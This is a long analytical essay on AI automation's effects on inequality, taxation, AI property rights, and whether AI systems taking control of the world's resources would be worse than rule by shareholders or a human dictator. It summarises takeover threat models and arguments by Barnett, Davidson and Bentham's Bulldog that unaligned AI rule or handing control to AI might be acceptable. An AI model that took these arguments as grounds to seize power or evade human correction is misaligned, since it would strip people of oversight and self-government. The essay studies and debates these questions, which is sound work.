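Even if humanity kept its capital, many people would still have none. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from December 2025, the Stanford University economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel report that 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and that about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, usually a home. A cheap house in Kansas City contributes nothing to an automated economy, and the land under it is a small part of its price. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

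They use the Gini coefficient to compare how concentrated income and wealth are. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything.

| What it measures | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Highest national income figure on record (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of publicly traded shares | Well over 0.9 |

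If all income came from capital, income would be at least as unequal as wealth is now. It would probably be more unequal, because the stocks that would gain most from automation are the most unequally held form of wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient of 0.95 as an example of where inequality might settle, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

Trammell and Patel don't expect it to settle. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation, because rich people save more and earn better returns, unless wars or strong redistribution interrupt this. They think he was wrong about the past because, as in Korinek and Suh's model, more machines made workers scarcer and better paid, and each extra machine earned its owner less. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies,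 which supports this view of capital and labour for the United States.

Full automation would remove that check. The capital owners' share of income would rise towards 100%, and differences in saving would compound without limit. Suppose capital returns 20% a year and is everyone's only income. If one family saves 90% of its income and another saves 50%, their fortunes grow by 18% and 10% a year. If the first family starts out ten times as rich as the second, it is about 82 times as rich after thirty years. By then the second family's fortune has also grown to about 17 times its original size, while a family that began with nothing still has nothing.

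Rich investors may also get better returns. When Trammell and Patel wrote, an ordinary American couldn't buy shares in the AI company xAI through a workplace pension, but the Sultan of Oman could invest in it. Private firms' share of US corporate capital had grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would also suffer, because they have caught up mainly by combining imported machines with underused workers, which would no longer give them an advantage. In the Forethought podcast interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Trammell also discusses whether autocracies might outgrow democracies after such a change.

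This supports only part of the optimists' case. Owners of ordinary share portfolios could become very rich, as the second family does. People who have only their labour to sell would get none of these gains from ownership unless somebody redistributes them.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel propose a progressive tax on capital itself, in every country at once. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and top up small ones, perhaps with a grant to every child at birth. They think redistribution would in one way be easier than today, because governments would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings so that they work hard.

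Taxing capital would be harder in other ways. When capital does all the producing, a tax that discourages saving also slows growth. Capital could also leave more easily, since a robot factory doesn't need a trained local workforce. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and she puts all her new investment into the other. She would have twice as much there after around a decade at a return of 5% a year, but within a year at 100%. A country that attracted capital this way might soon be too powerful for the others to punish, so Trammell and Patel want the tax to be global, though they admit agreement would be difficult. Governments could tax land and minerals without driving them abroad, but these bring in only about 5% of world income.

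Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both halves of the argument: that labour's share of income will fall to zero, and that a global capital tax would then be essentially the only way to contain inequality. Another economist, Tom Holden, objected that inequality in consumption is what matters, so governments should tax consumption and not investment. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue returned to everyone in equal amounts, needn't discourage saving. But they want to spread power as well as income, and such a tax would let ownership keep concentrating.

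In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz doesn't see why the inequality would matter. If he and his family could have a thousand times what they have now and never grow old, he would happily let other people own galaxies. But he thinks people without capital would need transfers to survive, since falling prices don't help someone with no money. He expects a very small tax to be enough. In the example economy whose total spending grows from 100 to 1,637 in twenty years, a 5% tax on the total would raise about 82, nearly as much as total spending at the start.

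Zvi objects to assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. They take for granted that people will still own most of the capital, make sensible decisions about it in a world of far cleverer machines, and have a government that can collect taxes. If these assumptions hold, he says, the conclusions about inequality follow easily and a small tax would make everyone rich, but if they don't, the distribution of wealth among people is the wrong thing to worry about.

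Trammell and Patel reject the idea that citizens keep the vote only because the economy needs their work. They argue that people also have power if they can cause enough damage, and that technology may spread that ability widely. They compare political power to physical fitness, which people used to get from their work and now have to get at the gym. Democracies would similarly have to find a deliberate way to give ordinary citizens enough power to be heard. Kulveit objects, in a reply that Zvi endorses, that people's share of useful military strength would go to zero along with their share of capital, so their threats would be ineffective. Trammell and Patel don't describe a system that would deal with this.

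### Would people still have jobs?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, thinks the problem is less likely than it looks. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that if AI can do every job, everyone can have food, clothes and any service they like, and it hardly matters who owns the robots. He also finds it odd to imagine machines that capable still being under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that they would escape control, and if they didn't, he would expect people to change their ideas about property.

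Thompson also expects work to survive. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture, and two centuries later 1% did, as people moved into jobs that nobody could have described beforehand, such as podcasting. He thinks people will always want some things from other people, including art, company and love, and will pay for them because a human provides them. He says that since Trammell and Patel assume envy will survive abundance, they should allow that this preference may survive too.

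The preference for work done by people is real, and Korinek and Suh found that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people. But Thompson's first argument doesn't show that people would receive what robots could make. Some people may have no claim on food even if the world can produce plenty of it. Jobs that rely on the preference for human work also need customers who share it and have money to spend. If a few rich owners did most of the spending, everyone else would depend on how much those owners valued human company. If AI systems did most of the spending, there might be very little demand for human work.

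### A tax on the use of AI

Trammell and Patel's tax is meant for a fully automated economy and needs worldwide agreement. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a position paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose token taxes, which a single country could introduce much sooner. They ask researchers to make the idea a priority.

Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, often parts of words, and companies commonly charge by the token. A token tax adds a percentage to the bill. At a 10% rate, a company that charges a customer a dollar owes the government ten cents. The revenue goes to the country where the customer uses the model, wherever the company keeps its computers, which would help countries that have no AI industry of their own.

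Governments need new revenue because they now rely so heavily on taxing work. Irwin and colleagues take a formula from earlier work by Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε describes how strongly the amount of taxable work responds to taxation. If ε is 0.5, for example, the limit is about 49% of GDP when capital's share is 35%, and under 10% when capital's share is 90%.

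Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud firms that run an AI company's models check how many tokens it has sold. These firms would first compare reported use with their own records, without looking inside the model. If that failed, they would charge a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed too, they would inspect the system itself. The rates would have to vary because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. Customers who run models on their own machines could escape the tax, which the paper lists as an unsolved problem. The paper doesn't estimate how much a token tax would raise.

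The tax would also cover less than its name suggests. To avoid slowing investment, Irwin and colleagues would apply it only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. A bank that replaced its clerks with AI would pay nothing extra, even though Irwin and colleagues present the tax as a way to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. They also design it for an economy in which people are still the main consumers. It wouldn't reach an economy where AI systems mostly buy from one another, the kind that worries Kulveit and colleagues most.

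Irwin and colleagues want the token tax soon because they doubt that governments will want it later. A government that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to look after them, but one that lives on revenue from AI, as some states now live on oil, might not bother to share the proceeds. However, the tax would itself give governments an income that doesn't depend on anyone's work. An early law could set up the payments and get people used to receiving them, but a later government could repeal it.

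### A stake in the law for AI systems

Shares, pensions and tax revenue are all claims that somebody has to honour. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doesn't understand why people expect property to survive a change this large, since he thinks it often hasn't in the past. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, thinks a superintelligent machine would ignore human title deeds. Zvi, who quotes them both, adds that an essay calling for heavy taxes on wealth shouldn't assume that owners will keep everything they have.

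In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues for letting AI systems own property too, because systems with savings of their own would have something to lose if they overthrew the legal order. He compares this to the other 49 American states, which could change the constitution to let them seize Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion excluding federal property, and would easily win a war. He thinks they don't partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards, and people would stop working and investing. When the Bolsheviks seized industry and crops between 1918 and 1921, production collapsed and Lenin had to retreat from the policy. AI systems that robbed people would similarly have to worry about being robbed themselves.

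This wouldn't require AI systems to like people or need their labour. It could work even on a system whose only goal was to make paperclips, because earning money and buying paperclips would be less risky for the system than rebelling. Assadi adds that if AI systems could keep their wages, companies would recover their training costs only from systems that chose to pay them back, so companies would have more reason to build systems that wanted to do so.

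In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein use game theory to make a related case. They argue that under present law, people and AI systems are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling the other first, even though both would be better off at peace. If AI systems could make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, the two sides could build up a pattern of small trades that neither would want to lose. Assadi notes that their version assumes AI systems would want to buy human labour.

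When a reader at LessWrong asked whether AI systems with property would soon own all of it, Salib and Goldstein pointed to comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because he frees her to spend more time practicing law. People might likewise stay worth hiring even if AI systems did everything better. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a machine can do the secretary's work for less than he spends on food, he won't be able to earn enough from that work to feed himself.

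Zvi objects more directly to Assadi's argument. He says AI systems could agree to respect one another's property but take people's, which he thinks societies have often done to rich but powerless groups. Assadi considers this possibility but doubts that AI systems would exclude people in this way, as long as many different systems had developed within companies and partnerships with people. He thinks they would be more likely to do so if people denied them any rights, since slave revolts have often ended in massacres of free people. Beren instead wants to prevent the self-supporting AI systems that Assadi wants to bring under the law.

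The history of conquest partly supports Assadi. Britain let some Indian royal houses keep their lands until 1948, and even the Mongols and the conquistadors didn't take everything. The hardest case for him is Tasmania, where settlers killed or removed a people who shared no legal system with them. The Cherokees are also a bigger problem for his argument than he acknowledges. They had taken up modern farming and had treaties with the federal government, and the United States expelled them anyway. Assadi argues that this was a mistake that hurt the United States, because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate and worsened later wars. He may be right, but the Cherokees still lost their land. If powerful parties sometimes rob weaker ones against their own interests, then self-interest isn't enough to protect people.

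Assadi says his proposal would fail if a single AI system became stronger than everyone else within days, because that system would not need to keep anyone's trust. He puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10%. He also accepts that it would fail if AI systems coordinated so well that they no longer needed property law among themselves. Secure property does little for people who don't own much. They would still depend on support funded by taxes, and most of those taxes would have to come from AI systems if those systems came to own most of the capital.

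## The case that AI purposes are no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials

Suppose that ownership, taxes and the law do keep people comfortable, but AI systems still come to decide what most of the world's resources are for. Whether this is bad depends largely on what they would do with the resources, compared with what powerful people would do. Christiano thought there would be legitimate arguments about this but didn't set them out. A defender of AI might argue as follows:

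1. Companies and governments already direct much of the world's wealth towards ends that most people didn't choose, such as returns for shareholders or a minister's private fortune.
2. Many people object to this, but nobody calls it the end of human civilisation.
3. When power passes from one group to another, the future gets worse only if the new holders use the power worse or do harm in taking it.
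4. AI systems would probably not use it worse than shareholders and corrupt officials do, and they might gain it without harming anyone.
5. So if AI systems came to steer the future, that alone would not make it much worse.

Anyone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves, well or badly, will reject the third premise. The second premise also supports the argument less than it seems to. People tolerate shareholders and officials partly because laws and elections limit what they can do, and partly because the money benefits someone. A dividend may pay for a pensioner's heating, and a corrupt minister's bribes may buy a villa for his family. An AI system that had learned to pursue profit might want it for its own sake, and then the money might not benefit any human. Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, particularly whether AI systems would want anything worthwhile in place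 of these human benefits.

### Three ways of judging an AI civilisation

Barnett has defended something close to the fourth premise. In his 2024 essay on the moral value of unaligned AIs, he compares a future shaped by AI systems that share human preferences with one shaped by systems that don't. He finds that which future is better depends on which of three moral views one holds.

Total utilitarians think the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing, no matter who has it. Some measure wellbeing by pleasant experiences and others by satisfied preferences, but none give a preference extra weight because a human has it. Barnett reasons that if AI systems will get what they want whether or not they are aligned, making them want what people want adds little to total wellbeing. He concludes that on this view the value of alignment is very uncertain and could be close to zero.

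He considers that alignment might still matter because aligned systems might be more likely to be conscious, or more likely to create happy beings on purpose. He answers the first point by arguing that an AI system with a pointless goal could still enjoy reaching it. A person who longs for a luxury watch gets real satisfaction from owning one, and he doesn't see why the satisfaction of a system that longed to make a paperclip should count for less.

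He responds to the second by arguing that people set a low standard. Few of them are total utilitarians. They bring other conscious creatures into the world mostly for food, and they would rather keep a forest than replace it with data centres full of contented digital minds. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. AI systems that learn from human writing will pick up human moral ideas, and he sees no strong reason to think they would act on those ideas less often than people do.

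Someone who values the human species for its own sake, beyond the individuals in it, would think that no AI civilisation, however happy, could make up for the loss of humanity. On this view, unaligned AI is clearly worse than aligned AI, and even a small risk of extinction justifies delay. She would accept a hundred-year wait for a cure for ageing, and billions of early deaths, to cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Barnett rejects this view because it favours beings for belonging to a particular species.

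Barnett also thinks unaligned AI would be worse for people alive now, because systems that shared their preferences would have strong reasons to protect them. But someone who cares mainly about present people, rather than the survival of the species, has to count what those people lose by waiting. Barnett is drawn to both total utilitarianism and concern for present people, and he supports alignment work mainly for the sake of present people.

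In an earlier online exchange, Barnett roughly estimated that if building aligned AI immediately is worth 100, building unaligned AI immediately is worth 15, though he said he hadn't thought about the numbers much. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who has argued with him at length, guessed that AI systems that took over might achieve 10 to 30% of the possible value. So a leading defender of unaligned AI and one of his main critics both expected it to lose most of the value. But they were comparing it with a future in which alignment succeeds, and a future controlled by shareholders and corrupt officials might also score 15.

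### Grandchildren and machines

Human values change even without AI. Utilitarianism, for example, hardly existed 500 years ago. Barnett says the present generation will be replaced anyway, either by later generations of humans as its members die of old age, or possibly by AI systems. Few people regard the birth of grandchildren as a catastrophe, though grandchildren may come to hold beliefs that would horrify their grandparents.

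Rohin Shah, who also works on AI alignment, answered with a simple model. Suppose that a civilisation could hold any of a million sets of values, and that people now hold a thousand of them in equal measure, including Shah's. AI systems that preserve the human mix give his values a weight of 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that unaligned systems pick *S* sets of values at random from the million. The chance that Shah's are among them is *S*/1,000,000, and if they are, they get 1/*S* of the weight. On average, his values get

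(S/1,000,000) × (1/S) = 1/1,000,000

which is a thousand times less. Anyone whose values are already in the mix should therefore prefer keeping it to drawing a new one.

The size of the gap depends on the random draw, which Shah chose only to make the point clear. AI systems learn from human writing, so some of their values may come from people. If a fraction *c* of the weight carries over from the human mix and the rest is random, Shah's values get *c*/1,000 + (1 − *c*)/1,000,000. That is about half the weight they would have had under aligned AI if half carries over, and about a tenth if a tenth does. The model doesn't show which fraction is more realistic.

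Shah expects future people's values to be closer to his than an unaligned AI's would be, because he shares much more background with them. He has some worries about future people too, and would think it very bad if they came to believe that the only glory was in war and that they had a duty to enslave their enemies.

Barnett replies that values can move away from ours without getting worse. He argues that genetic engineering, copying human minds onto computers or the arrival of conscious aliens would all change the mix of values, but that someone who cares impartially about wellbeing needn't regret any of them. Shah is fairly comfortable with the engineered and copied humans, whose values he expects to stay close to his, but he would worry about the aliens.

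Shah's argument applies to anyone who wants their own values to prevail, including a devout Catholic or a lover of wilderness, and not only to utilitarians. It is much weaker for someone who thinks that satisfying an AI system's preferences is good whatever those preferences are.

### Peaceful and violent loss of power

The comparison with generations fails if AI systems take control by force, because grandchildren usually inherit from their grandparents without violence. Barnett doubts that AI systems will use force. He thinks it more likely that no single system will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects unaligned systems to campaign for legal rights, find jobs and trade their work for property. He compares them to genetically engineered people, who might become much cleverer than everyone else but would probably still work within existing institutions.

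Whether people lose control peacefully or violently matters enormously to someone who cares mainly about people now alive, because a violent change could kill them all. It also matters a great deal to someone who wants the human species to survive, since people could lose most of their influence peacefully and remain as numerous as before. A strict total utilitarian would consider eight billion deaths terrible but small compared with a future that might contain vastly more lives, and would care about the violence mainly as evidence of what the new rulers were like.

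A peaceful change could still happen without people's agreement. A farmer who sells their farm to a richer neighbour names a price and signs a contract. But if companies hand one task after another to AI because their competitors have done so, humanity as a whole never decides to give up control, and nobody can ask for anything in return.

### Which AI systems would be good successors

In 2018, the year before his passage about divided elites, Christiano wrote about when unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He thought that people who were happy to let AI systems do whatever the systems chose were picturing them as humanity's children, but could just as well picture them as companies. Optimists imagine AI spreading through the universe and making strange art. He found it equally realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading instead and maximising profit, or whatever profit had by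 then become. He thought such a future might have value but saw no obvious reason to think it would.

An automated PepsiCo that worked only for itself would have no shareholders to spend the profit, which makes it harder to argue that AI purposes are no worse than those of shareholders.

Christiano also distinguished between how to treat an AI system and whether to let it rule. A system that can suffer deserves kindness, but its goals may still be worthless or dreadful, as a tyrant's can be even though he feels pain. Christiano worried that developers would soon be able to make systems extremely good at winning sympathy, and that anyone who then questioned whether those systems should have power would look like a monster.

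Yet he didn't think every unaligned AI would be a bad successor. He appealed to the golden rule, and imagined people creating AI by simulating a planet until intelligent life evolved there. They would test whether the simulated civilisation was decent, meaning that it would give control to another decent civilisation rather than run a serious risk of extinction. If it passed, they would give it control of the real world. If every decent civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds, which seemed to him much better than each accepting a 10% chance of extinction.

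Christiano called the plan completely insane and hideously difficult to carry out. He meant it only to show that an AI system could be a good successor without sharing human preferences, especially if it came from a process like the one that produced people. Companies that train AI systems to do paid work use a very different process. If he had to guess, Christiano said, choosing a good unaligned successor could recover 25% of the value people would otherwise lose by failing at alignment. He thought further reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90%.

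Even if people knew how to build a successor that would probably be good, he would still strongly prefer aligned AI. People who keep control can think for longer and hand it over later, but once they give it up, they may never get it back. This argument doesn't depend on a particular moral theory, because it appeals to anyone who is unsure which theory is right. Shareholders and officials pose less of this risk, because even when they rule badly, the next generation usually has some choice.

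Barnett thinks this gives human values an unjustified special status. An option is worth keeping only if its owner is likely to use it well, and he doubts that people would.

### When one person takes power instead

AI systems may look better when compared with a person who seizes control of everything. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares a person using AI to take over the world with an AI system doing so for itself, and on balance leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad. He works at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, and calls the essay a rough research note.

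He starts from the claim that the AI systems of the time were nicer, more patient and more honest than most people. He attributes this to differences in how people and AI systems learned to behave. Evolution favored human ancestors who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and everyday life often still rewards such selfishness. Developers reward AI systems for appearing kind and helpful, and can watch a system in training much more closely than parents can watch a child.

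But a person or AI system that seizes the world would not be typical of its kind, and Davidson thinks this could reverse the comparison. In an example with invented numbers, people's moral scores average 0 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. AI systems average 1, but with a standard deviation of 3, because nobody knows much about what future systems will value. Any person or AI system that scores below −2 would seize power given the chance. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the results are as follows.

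| | Average score | Share that would seize power | Average score of those that would |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 2.3% | −2.4 |
| AI systems | 1 | 15.9% | −3.6 |

The AI systems are better on average, but those that would seize power are worse than the people who would.

Davidson then argues that a cutoff of this kind misdescribes the problem. Whether a system seizes power depends mostly on how far it respects rules and accepts correction, and only partly on how good its long-term aims are. A system with excellent aims might take over to achieve them. So an AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system cooperative, but would be only moderate evidence that its aims were bad. He also expects that people would recognise and broadly approve of those aims.

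He is more pessimistic about the people who would seize the world. They are likely to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and some may be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks AI systems are less likely to be. But a ruler who already had everything might have less reason to mistreat others. A human ruler might also make disastrous mistakes that a cleverer AI system would avoid, unless the ruler followed AI advice.

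A world dictator is a much lower standard for AI to meet than ordinary shareholders are. A nurse whose pension fund owns a few shares did nothing ruthless to get them, and because millions of owners want different things, no single owner's cruelty determines what happens to the world. A corrupt official has shown that he will break rules for gain, but he usually wants personal wealth rather than control of the world. Someone could agree with Davidson that an AI dictator would be better than a human one and still prefer today's owners and officials to either.

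The bad selection effect Davidson describes also needn't apply when AI systems gain power gradually. Companies would adopt the systems that did the most useful work, not the ones most willing to rebel. Whether those systems had good aims would depend on how much good aims helped them sell more or cost less.

### Handing over to AI systems on purpose

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a more recent essay, makes the bolder argument that people should eventually let morally reflective AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. It argues that these systems could be more virtuous than people, much better at hard decisions, and quick enough to manage very rapid change. The essay holds that in the best future people are in some sense disempowered, much as voters already leave most decisions to their representatives. However, people might not be able to remove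 the AI systems the way voters can remove representatives.

Bentham's Bulldog expects humans to waste nearly all of the future's potential value if they stay in control, because people rarely think hard about what would be best and often ignore the answer when they do. In the essay's best future, AI systems find the correct moral values and act on them. If they instead follow a compromise among reasonable moral views, the future might be worth less than 10% as much. If nobody guides the future by any moral view, as is the case now, it might be worth less than 10% of the compromise, or under 1% of the best.

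These guesses support the claim that people are a poor standard, but they rest on a demanding view of what is good. A total utilitarian may think a galaxy without trillions of happy minds is almost entirely wasted. Someone who thinks a world of free, healthy and fairly contented people is already very good will not believe such a world has achieved less than 1%. The best of the three futures also depends on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.

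Bentham's Bulldog also wants strong evidence, before handing over control, that the AI systems aren't secretly pursuing other goals, that they change their values in response to good arguments, and that they have done well with smaller responsibilities such as running a company. Even this enthusiastic supporter of AI rule worries about a future in which amoral, profit-maximising systems control most of the world's resources. The future Christiano described in 2019 is much closer to that one than to the one the essay proposes.

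Moral reflection might not make AI systems kind, either. One critic suggests that after long thought, people and AI systems might both conclude that they should serve their own ends and cooperate only with those strong enough to matter. Powerful AI systems would then treat one another well and leave people out.

### Whether anyone would enjoy it

People know from their own lives what happiness and pain feel like, but nobody knows whether AI systems experience anything. If they don't, and if only experience matters, then a galaxy full of successful AI companies would have no more value than an empty one.

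Barnett doesn't think consciousness is likely to be rare. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, yet the last ancestor octopuses shared with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If those people are right, consciousness arose at least twice, in very different nervous systems. He adds that most theories of consciousness describe ways of processing information, which a machine might also use.

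He also argues that an AI civilisation could compare well with a human one even if we aren't certain that AI systems are conscious. If the chance that they are conscious is 70%, their civilisation would need about 1.4 times as much apparent happiness as a human one to have the same expected value, and he thinks AI minds might get more wellbeing out of each unit of energy than people do. But if the chance is 1%, it would need a hundred times as much.

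Shah is less confident that AI systems feel pleasure or pain. He thinks these feelings help people learn. But AI systems are usually trained by a separate procedure that adjusts them according to a score they never receive, so it is unclear what in the system would play the role of pain.

The worry also applies to futures in which shareholders stay in charge. AI systems would still do most of the work, and their owners would probably choose the cheapest designs. Barnett points out that the pressure to cut costs would be the same under aligned and unaligned AI, so the workers might be equally conscious or unconscious in both cases. The only clear difference would be whom the work was done for.

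The importance of whether AI systems can feel anything depends on the moral theory. It is crucial for utilitarians who count experiences, but it may not matter at all for those who count satisfied preferences, if a system can have preferences without feeling anything. Someone who values the human species for itself, or cares mainly about people now alive, wouldn't accept even happy machines as a substitute for humans.

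Conscious AI systems could even be bad news for people who care most about preventing suffering. One person with this view, replying to Christiano's essay, pointed out that pain might be the simplest way to guide behaviour, since evolution came up with it. An AI ruler that didn't care about suffering might therefore build huge numbers of workers that could suffer. Human rulers might at least object, though the treatment of farm animals suggests that people tolerate a good deal of suffering when it is useful to them.

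### Good done on purpose

Greenblatt objects that Barnett focuses on value created as a side effect of production and trade. Greenblatt expects nearly all of the value in the far future to come instead from people or AI systems that deliberately try to create good lives. Someone who uses a computer to create as much happiness as possible should create far more of it than someone who uses the computer to run a warehouse, even if the warehouse software enjoys its work.

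On this view, a few altruists could produce more value than everyone else combined. Suppose they control 10% of resources and get 100 times as much good out of each unit as other people do by accident. They would then produce 10 units of value for every 0.9 from everyone else, or about 92% of the total. Greenblatt adds that selfish people might mostly compete for things like the best land on Earth, which would let altruists buy up computing power cheaply.

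If he is right, shareholders could be better than the companies they own. A company may pursue only profit, but a shareholder can give her profits away. Greenblatt notes that some of the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they call altruism. An automated PepsiCo with no owners would have no one to give its profits away.

Barnett asks why people should be more likely than AI systems to do good on purpose. He also thinks an AI system's happiness counts just as much if the system pursued it selfishly. Greenblatt answers that selfish beings would have little reason to create many others, so there would be far fewer happy lives. He expects thoughtful people who reflect for a long time to reach moral views fairly close to his own, and expects less agreement from AI systems. He summarizes this position without arguing for it in full.

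This objection depends heavily on moral theory. It is strong if the value of the future grows with the number of good lives in it, as total utilitarians believe, but someone who mainly wants people alive today to be safe and free has little reason to care what altruists might one day do with distant computers.

### Good behaviour without power

Whatever moral theory is right, the optimists also need AI systems that behave well now to keep doing so once they have power, which many people fail to do. Barnett accepts that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, might have understood human morality without caring about it. But he thinks it simpler to suppose that its good behaviour was genuine and that later systems can learn to behave well in the same way. He expects people to be able to train systems slightly cleverer than themselves, because judging an action is usually easier than thinking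 of it, and then to use those systems to help train still cleverer ones.

One critic replied that, in a published experiment, such a chain of models had helped with chess puzzles but not with judging chatbots' answers. Another reason for caution is that when El and Zou trained models to win over an audience, false claims began to appear in their output.

Davidson raises a related problem with his own argument. He expects developers to train future systems mostly on tasks such as programming, where success can be scored automatically, and to pay much less attention to kindness or honesty. The systems might then learn to care about making steady progress, using resources well and doing only what the task requires. If such systems took over, they might spend much of the future on things of no value to people. He still expects some good to come of a takeover, because the systems would have had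 at least a little training in decency.

Davidson expects AI counsellors, carers and teachers to get a lot of such training, and AI systems in manufacturing, logistics or research to get little. People would then judge AI by the friendly systems they talked to, while less friendly ones ran much of the economy. He suggests using simulated companies to train AI systems that write software. The systems would have to deal with colleagues and customers, and people would sometimes check how they behaved as well as whether their programs worked.

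## Whether more capable agents take more from the people they serve

People employ managers, lawyers and ministers even though these agents have their own goals. Economists have spent decades studying how much such agents can take from the people who rely on them. If AI systems are similar, this work should show roughly how much people would lose by delegating to AI, and whether they would lose more as AI became more capable.

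### What hidden effort costs

Agency rent is what an agent gains beyond the minimum pay it would accept for the job, because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does. Suppose an owner hires a manager for a project that brings in 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success is 0.9 if the manager works hard and 0.6 if he doesn't. Working hard is as bad for him as losing 3. The owner sees only the result. She can reward him for success but can't fine him for failure.

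If she pays a bonus *b* for success, he works hard only when

0.9*b* − 3 ≥ 0.6*b*

so the bonus must be at least the cost of effort divided by the gain in probability, 3/0.3 = 10. After the cost of his effort, the manager then gains 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 on average, and this is his rent. The owner keeps 0.9 × 90 = 81. If she could watch him work, she would pay him 3 and keep 87, but 81 is still much better than the 60 she would get by paying nothing and letting him idle.

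The rent grows when results are a weaker sign of effort. If an idle manager succeeds with a probability of 0.7, the bonus rises to 15 and the rent to 10.5. The owner still gains by paying the bonus, because she keeps 76.5, and an idle manager would bring her only 70. But once an idle manager's chance of success passes about 0.74, she does better to let him idle, so the rent in this example never exceeds about 13.

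A fine would remove the rent. If the manager received 4 for success and paid 6 for failure, he would still have reason to work hard, and he would earn on average exactly the 3 that hard work costs him. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds it unclear how to fine an AI agent, so the version without fines may describe AI better.

### Hanson's objection

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Robin Hanson used this literature to argue against Christiano's scenario. He finds it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the work that people delegate. In the example, doubling both the value of the project and the cost of effort doubles both the manager's rent, to 12, and what the owner keeps, to 162. Hanson reads Christiano as claiming that losses to AI agents would grow so much faster than the gains that people would end up worse off than before, and Hanson knows of no support for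 this in the research.

Hanson lists many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, agents who are difficult to replace and agents who can easily coordinate with one another, but he doesn't list intelligence. In most of the models, agents reason perfectly, and the losses are still usually modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing ministers. He says it is far from obvious that the child does worse with more capable ministers, and he suspects the child does better. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different has to show why.

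The small model partly supports him. If *p* is the chance of success with effort, *p*₀ the chance without it and *c* the cost of effort, the rent is

*p*₀*c* / (*p* − *p*₀)

Greater ability can raise or lower a manager's rent. He may find hard work easier, and if his cost falls from 3 to 1.5, his rent falls from 6 to 3. But he may also get passable results without trying, and a rise in *p*₀ from 0.6 to 0.7 raised the rent to 10.5. By the formula alone, the rent would grow without limit as *p*₀ approached *p*, but the owner would stop paying the bonus well before that.

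### Ministers who took the throne

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, discussed the case of the child monarch in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. His example was Edward V of England, whose protector deposed him, took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, a kingdom in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old Athitayawong after 36 days. Adult emperors and tsars have also lost their thrones to advisers. Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study places where strong institutions punish an agent who goes too far. If he is right, Hanson's conclusion depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain AI systems as well.

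One commenter objected that Armstrong had cherry-picked failures. If clever agents are especially dangerous to weaker principals, advisers should depose child rulers more often than adult ones, but nobody in the discussion had figures on that. Another commenter thought Hanson had answered the wrong question, because more capable agents might do better on average and still do more damage when they fail.

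The coups do show a gap in the model, whose manager can idle but can't run off with the 100. If he could, his rent would give him a reason to stay loyal. At 5% interest, an income of 6 a year forever is worth 120 today, which is more than the 100 he could steal from one project. But the rent wouldn't restrain him if he could also take the owner's house and savings, just as a protector's pay didn't stop Richard III from taking the kingdom.

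Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, who quoted Christiano's reply to Hanson in their 2020 essay on principals and agents, agree that most principal-agent models assume courts will enforce any contract. They think the assumption is reasonable while AI systems are about as clever as people, or if powerful AI systems do the enforcing. They add that people who couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems would soon notice and stop using them. This wouldn't help people who noticed too late or could no longer manage without the systems.

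### When the agent knows more than the principal

Carlier and Davidson give another reason to doubt that the literature settles the matter. A model whose agents all reason perfectly can't show what happens as agents become cleverer, and in most models the principal reasons at least as well as the agent. After a long search that included asking several specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent.

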